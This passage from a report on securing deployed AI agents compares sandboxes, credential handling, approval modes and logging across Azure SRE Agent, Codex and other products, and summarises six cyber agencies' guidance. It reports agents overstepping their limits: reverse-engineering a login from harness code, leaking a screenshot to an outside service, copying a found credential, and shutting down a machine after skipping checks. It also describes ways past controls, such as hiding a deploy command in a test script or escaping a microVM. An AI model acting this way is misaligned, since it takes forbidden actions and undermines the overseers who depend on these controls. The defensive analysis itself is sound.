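Retrying is safe if nothing has changed yet, and if the change is complete, checking first avoids most duplicates. A half-finished change is much harder to repair. All the successes in the middle column came from one workflow, where the agent could check which part had finished and continue from there. In the other workflows, either checking didn't reveal the half-finished change or the agent had no way to repair it.

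These figures measure whether an agent can finish a task after a fault, so they aren't comparable with AgentRewind's 30%. They also don't cover compensating actions, which Sah and colleagues left out of the comparison because the agents had no predefined way to reverse each operation.

The remaining option for irreversible effects is to delay them. Tracekit Box returns an agent's changes to a project as a list of proposed edits and applies each one only after a check. Similarly, the law firm's mail gateway could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes before delivery. An employee who noticed the wrong attachment could then cancel the email, although every correct email would also arrive ten minutes late.

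## How deployed systems combine permissions, logs and sandboxes

Agent products combine these controls in different ways, and how much protection the controls give often depends on the customer's settings. Microsoft has explained the reasoning behind one product, Azure SRE Agent, in unusual detail. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates faults in a company's cloud systems and can restart, resize or reconfigure the machines involved.

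### Azure SRE Agent: human review or standing credentials

Microsoft had two obvious ways to run such an agent. It could require a person to approve every change, but someone would still be operating the system "one click at a time", as Microsoft puts it in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026). Or it could give the agent standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks. The agent could then repair a fault at three in the morning, but nobody would be there to stop a bad repair.

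Four mistakes by the agent, none caused by an attacker, led the engineers to look for another arrangement. In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The harness was supposed to fetch a new one, but its source code was on the same machine, and the agent used it to work out the login procedure. The agent then asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens in a file to reuse. Another time, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free online text-recognition service. It was a test image, but customer data could have leaked the same way.

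The third mistake was well meant. The agent found a credential in a customer's code and copied it to two more places where nobody would look for one. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to long-term memory with a note never to use it.

In the fourth case, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway.

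### Moving control into the runtime

Microsoft had been running the harness, the tools, the credentials and the agent's programs on one machine, a layout inherited from coding assistants. Checks on that machine were of limited use because the agent could read, change or bypass them. Microsoft therefore moved the tools and the agent's programs into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the harness and its credentials outside. The agent can still install packages and start programs in the microVM, but it can't reach the code that issues credentials or enforces policy.

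The tools log in to outside services by credential injection, as in Ghosh's Tracekit Box, so they hold only a placeholder for the real credential. Microsoft's placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent gets a placeholder for uploading changes to one branch of a repository, a malicious script that copies the placeholder can't use it on another repository, or on the same one a minute later.

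Placeholders don't protect credentials that arrive as data, like the one in the customer's code. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

None of this would have prevented the wrong shutdown, because the agent had permission to shut the machine down. Microsoft says the agent may currently read without approval, must wait for approval before changing anything, and can't delete anything. This rule is cautious, but it treats restarting a test machine like shutting down a critical production server. The engineers are therefore building a separate checker that rates each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. With two of the five safety checks missing, such a checker should refer the shutdown to a person. Microsoft admits that this is the least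 settled part of the design, so it has not fully resolved whether changes to live systems should go through review or rely on standing credentials.

One agent often serves a whole team, so a junior employee could save an instruction to its memory that the agent might later follow while working for an administrator. Microsoft therefore sets the available tools, memory and credentials according to the requester's role before the model starts work.

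The engineers later found two more gaps: the agent could carry out a forbidden action by a second route that bypassed the check, and an outside tool server could expand its functions after a customer had approved the server. Microsoft says it has closed both. Its article explains the design well but includes no attack tests or failure rates, so it offers little evidence of how well the design works.

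### What the default settings allow

Customers who keep the default settings may get less protection than the article suggests. According to Microsoft's documentation on run modes, the agent starts in review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode, where the agent can change live systems without approval if its identity has the necessary permission. Even in review mode, the "Approve" and "Deny" buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email without approval unless the customer adds a separate check.

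The documentation differs from the article on two other points. The article describes a sandbox that denies outgoing connections by default, but Microsoft's *Network Controls* gives "Unrestricted" as the default network mode. The article also describes a block on deletions, but Microsoft's guide to repairs describes the permissions of the agent's identity as the only constraint on its actions. The documents may refer to different parts of the product, but an operator should test both limits before relying on them.

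Customers give Azure SRE Agent one of two permission levels, Reader or Privileged. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* recommends Reader for read-only diagnosis. But a Reader agent can still close alerts and update monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, the account that groups its Azure resources. It can't restart a server with its own permissions, but it could close an alert that staff needed. If the agent needs to do more, an administrator can let it use their permissions for a single operation.

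The agent sends its activity records to the customer's monitoring account, including the address, duration and status code of every outgoing call. Microsoft discards the raw results of the agent's queries when the conversation ends. This protects personal data, but it means an investigator may be able to tell that the agent queried a system but not what the reply contained. Microsoft points out that when the agent works in Amazon's or Google's cloud, its activity also appears in that provider's audit logs. Investigators then have a second record from a system that Microsoft doesn't run.

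### Four other products

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy. Codex has no network access by default. On a developer's own computer, the operating system typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and the approval policy determines when it must ask before going further.

Users can have a second model answer these requests, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the change doesn't enlarge the workspace or turn on the network. If the second model refuses an action, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

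Users can also switch off both layers with a setting that OpenAI calls full access, though a company can block this setting for all its staff. In its own deployment, OpenAI allows only two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that limits writing to the workspace. Its network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

*Bounded Execution Enables Frictionless Low-Risk Actions*, an outside summary of OpenAI's account, lists the events that Codex can export to a company's logging system, including prompts, approvals, commands and network decisions. Claude Code's transcript stays on the user's machine. The agent cannot reach exported entries, but the harness writes the log in both products, so neither log is an independent record.

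Hong's AZOWL platform starts agents with read-only access and no tools, and organises permissions around tasks. A central server assigns each task to one computer for a limited time. Before a protected action, the software checks the assignment, the tool and any approval. In one test, Hong changed a delivery address after a person had approved it, and AZOWL sent nothing to the new address. A comparison program built with LangGraph, a general framework for agents, also sent nothing, so a company can get this protection from ordinary application code. Some of AZOWL's other checks don't block anything. For example, its shell command monitor can flag a command after it has run.

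An enterprise gateway, such as the one Zuplo sells, sits between a company's agents and their tools and doesn't need control of the agent's computer. With Zuplo's gateway, each agent logs in with its own identity and receives a token that works at only one tool server. If an operator revokes the token, the agent's next call fails. Zuplo reports testing this on one of its own agents during a run. Like other gateways, Zuplo's misses calls that take another route, and it can't control files on the agent's computer.

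Nvidia announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* describes it as an open-source combination of monitoring, restricted workspaces and access checks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it runs each agent in a kernel-isolated sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The separate hardware would help if an agent took over its host, because the operator could no longer trust software on that host to stop it. These descriptions come from an announcement rather than test results.

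The table compares the four systems whose controls the sources describe in most detail.

| | Codex | Azure SRE Agent | AZOWL | Zuplo's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | Prompts, approvals, commands and network decisions | Conversations, outgoing calls and errors | Assignments, approvals and results | Agent, tool and result of each call |
| Who writes it | The harness | Microsoft's service | The central server and the agent's computer | The gateway |
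| What the system verifies | That the sandbox mode is one the company allows | The agent's Azure identity and the user's role | The agent's computer and its current assignment | The agent's own identity |
| How it limits permissions | By folder, command and network address | By group of cloud resources and by user role | By task, tool and action | By tool server |
| What the agent can't do by default | Use the network or, typically, write outside the workspace | Reach the harness or its credentials | Use tools or make changes | Use its token at another tool server |
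| Who can widen the limits | The user, within the company's rules | The customer's administrators | An authorised reviewer, for a stated action | Whoever manages the gateway |

Only Codex and Azure SRE Agent run the agent's programs in a sandbox by default. A company could use one of these sandboxes and also send the agent's tool calls through a gateway, which would add a second place to block a call and a second log.

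### A coding agent's run from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding agent has to fix a date error in its invoicing program. The agent works on a copy of the code in a microVM that contains no credentials, and it can reach the network only through a proxy outside the microVM. It may run programs on the copy without asking. If it requests an address that isn't on the company's list of allowed addresses, the request goes to the developer who assigned the task. Only staff may deploy new versions to customers.

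The harness refuses any command that starts a deployment. According to OpenAI, companies can set this kind of rule in Codex, which can allow commands, forbid them or refer them for approval based on how they begin. The harness writes its own log, and the microVM's host, the proxy, the approval service and the deployment service each keep a separate one. The details in the table are invented.

| Action | Permission | Decision | Effect in the sandbox | Log entries |
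|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02: run the tests | Run any program on the copy of the code | Allowed | The tests run without network access, and 3 of 212 fail | Harness: command and result. Host: program start and exit code |
| 14:06: download a date package from a new address | Use listed addresses and ask about others | Referred to the developer, who approves one download at 14:08 | The proxy fetches this file and then closes the address again | Harness: request. Approval service: developer, address, package version, one use. Proxy: address, time and the file's fingerprint |
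| 14:15: deploy the new version | None | Denied | The command doesn't start, and the microVM has no route to the deployment service anyway | Harness: command, refusal and rule. Deployment service: no entry |

The developer's approval permits the download but doesn't show that the package is safe. If the package contains malicious code, the microVM limits what that code can do during the tests. It doesn't protect customers who run the released program, so someone has to review the package before it becomes part of that program.

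The next morning, customers complain that their invoices have the wrong dates. The deployment service's log shows that the developer's account released a new version at 14:31. An investigator can draw several conclusions:

- The agent did not release it from the microVM. The harness log contains one deployment attempt, which the harness refused. More importantly, the proxy has no record of a connection from the microVM to the deployment service, and there was no other way out.
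- The released program contains the package the developer approved, if its fingerprint matches the one in the proxy's log.
- Someone using the developer's account approved the download about two minutes after the request. The log can't show how carefully that person read it.

The logs don't show whether the wrong dates come from the package or from the agent's own changes. To find out, the investigator has to run the released version and inspect the code. The reason for the attempted deployment may also remain unclear, even if the agent wrote an explanation.

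### How the combination can fail

This investigation works because different systems control the actions and record them. Suppose the harness wrote the only log, and the microVM had a deployment key and open network access. The agent could put the deployment command in a test script. The harness would check only the command to run the tests, allow it and log a successful test run. Because of this one oversight, the deployment would be neither blocked nor logged. The second route Microsoft found past its own check was a similar weakness.

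The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other national cyber agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs updates on company devices and has broad access to their files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee isn't in the IT team.

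Another failure occurs when a single approval becomes standing access. If the developer's click had added the new address to the company's permanent list, any later task could have connected to it. A malicious document could then have caused the agent to send source code there, if the address accepted uploads. The proxy's log would show a permitted connection, and an investigator might have to search weeks of older entries to find the approval that allowed it.

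The agencies describe a support agent with the same weakness. It receives broad permissions when it starts and reuses those authorisation decisions for later requests. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and uses the earlier decisions to reach customers' accounts. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

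If the developer and the agent shared a deployment account, the 14:31 entry would not show which of them released the faulty version. The proxy's log could still show that the agent had not connected from its microVM, but only if the company kept that log and all the microVM's network traffic had to go through the proxy.

Separate accounts don't solve every problem of attribution. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The agent's identity is genuine, so the audit log looks normal. An investigator would also need to know where each instruction came from. All these scenarios are invented, so they show how controls can fail but not how often.

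The next table applies four separate failures to the coding agent, assuming that the other controls still work.

| Level that fails | Example | What remains | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Someone deletes the harness log | The controls still work, and the other logs show programs, connections and approvals | The record of the refused deployment, which never left the harness |
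| Verification | An attacker replaces the harness with an altered version | The microVM and proxy still limit it, and outside systems still log its connections | Confidence in the harness log and in the rule against deployment |
| Authorisation | Someone removes the deployment rule by mistake | The microVM still has no key or route to the deployment service, and the host and proxy log the attempt | Protection against misuse of addresses the proxy allows |
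| Containment | The agent escapes from the microVM | The deployment service still requires a staff credential and keeps its own log | Protection for files, keys and logs on the host |

In the last row, the deployment service protects the company only if the host has no staff credentials. If the agent finds such a credential, it can deploy as a member of staff, so the containment failure also defeats authorisation and attribution. The agent at PocketOS did much the same.

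### The guidance from six cyber agencies

The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They advise organisations to start with a small deployment, expand it as they learn, and consider whether simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process would be safer than giving it to an agent. Read strictly, this advice would rule out using an agent to restart production servers, one of the tasks for which Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent.

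Several recommendations would prevent the failures above. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to:

- limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times a task needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends
- check each request against a central policy while the agent is running, instead of relying on a decision made at the start
- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse any agent that isn't on a register of approved ones
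- run agents where they can't write to the logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it
- use several independent monitoring systems and compare the agents' own reports with the system logs

The last recommendation resembles the comparison that Dai and colleagues tested in *Hearsay*. The agencies don't explain how to match the records or handle false alarms, but they warn that agents can produce very large, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find.

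The agencies want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. This would exclude the design by Fatouros and colleagues, in which the main agent chooses how to route an action. The guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents that use the same model is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they may make the same mistake.

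The guidance makes about a hundred recommendations on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but it would be more useful if it ranked them or estimated how much each one reduces the risk. A small company could follow it and spend months on adversarial testing while its agents still shared one password. The guidance is also voluntary for most organisations, though Zuplo expects security reviewers to ask for the main controls it recommends by the end of 2026.

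### How many organisations have these controls

The available figures come from companies that sell security products. Zuplo quotes a 2026 analysis by Kiteworks, in which 63% of organisations could not limit their agents to a stated purpose, 60% could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate their AI systems from the wider network.

These figures can't show how many organisations have all three controls, because that depends on how much the groups overlap. The share could be anywhere from zero to 37%, since 63% lack the first control. The figures also don't cover logging or separate identities for agents. Zuplo quotes them without the sample size or the wording of the questions, and advises readers to treat them as a vendor's figures.

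*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably met all three of its conditions from start to finish. Each important action must be traceable to a person, it must stay within what that person delegated, and the person must be able to contest it afterwards. Companies rarely publish their full security arrangements, so the finding may partly reflect what they choose to disclose.

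Some organisations lack even simpler arrangements. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology consultancy Avanade, told IT Brew that no agent there should go live until someone has clearly identified the person to contact if it breaks. He said there is often no real answer to who that person is. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends tools that find every agent an organisation is running. Without such an inventory, a survey of agent controls may miss agents that employees installed without telling the security team, which are probably the least likely to have any controls.
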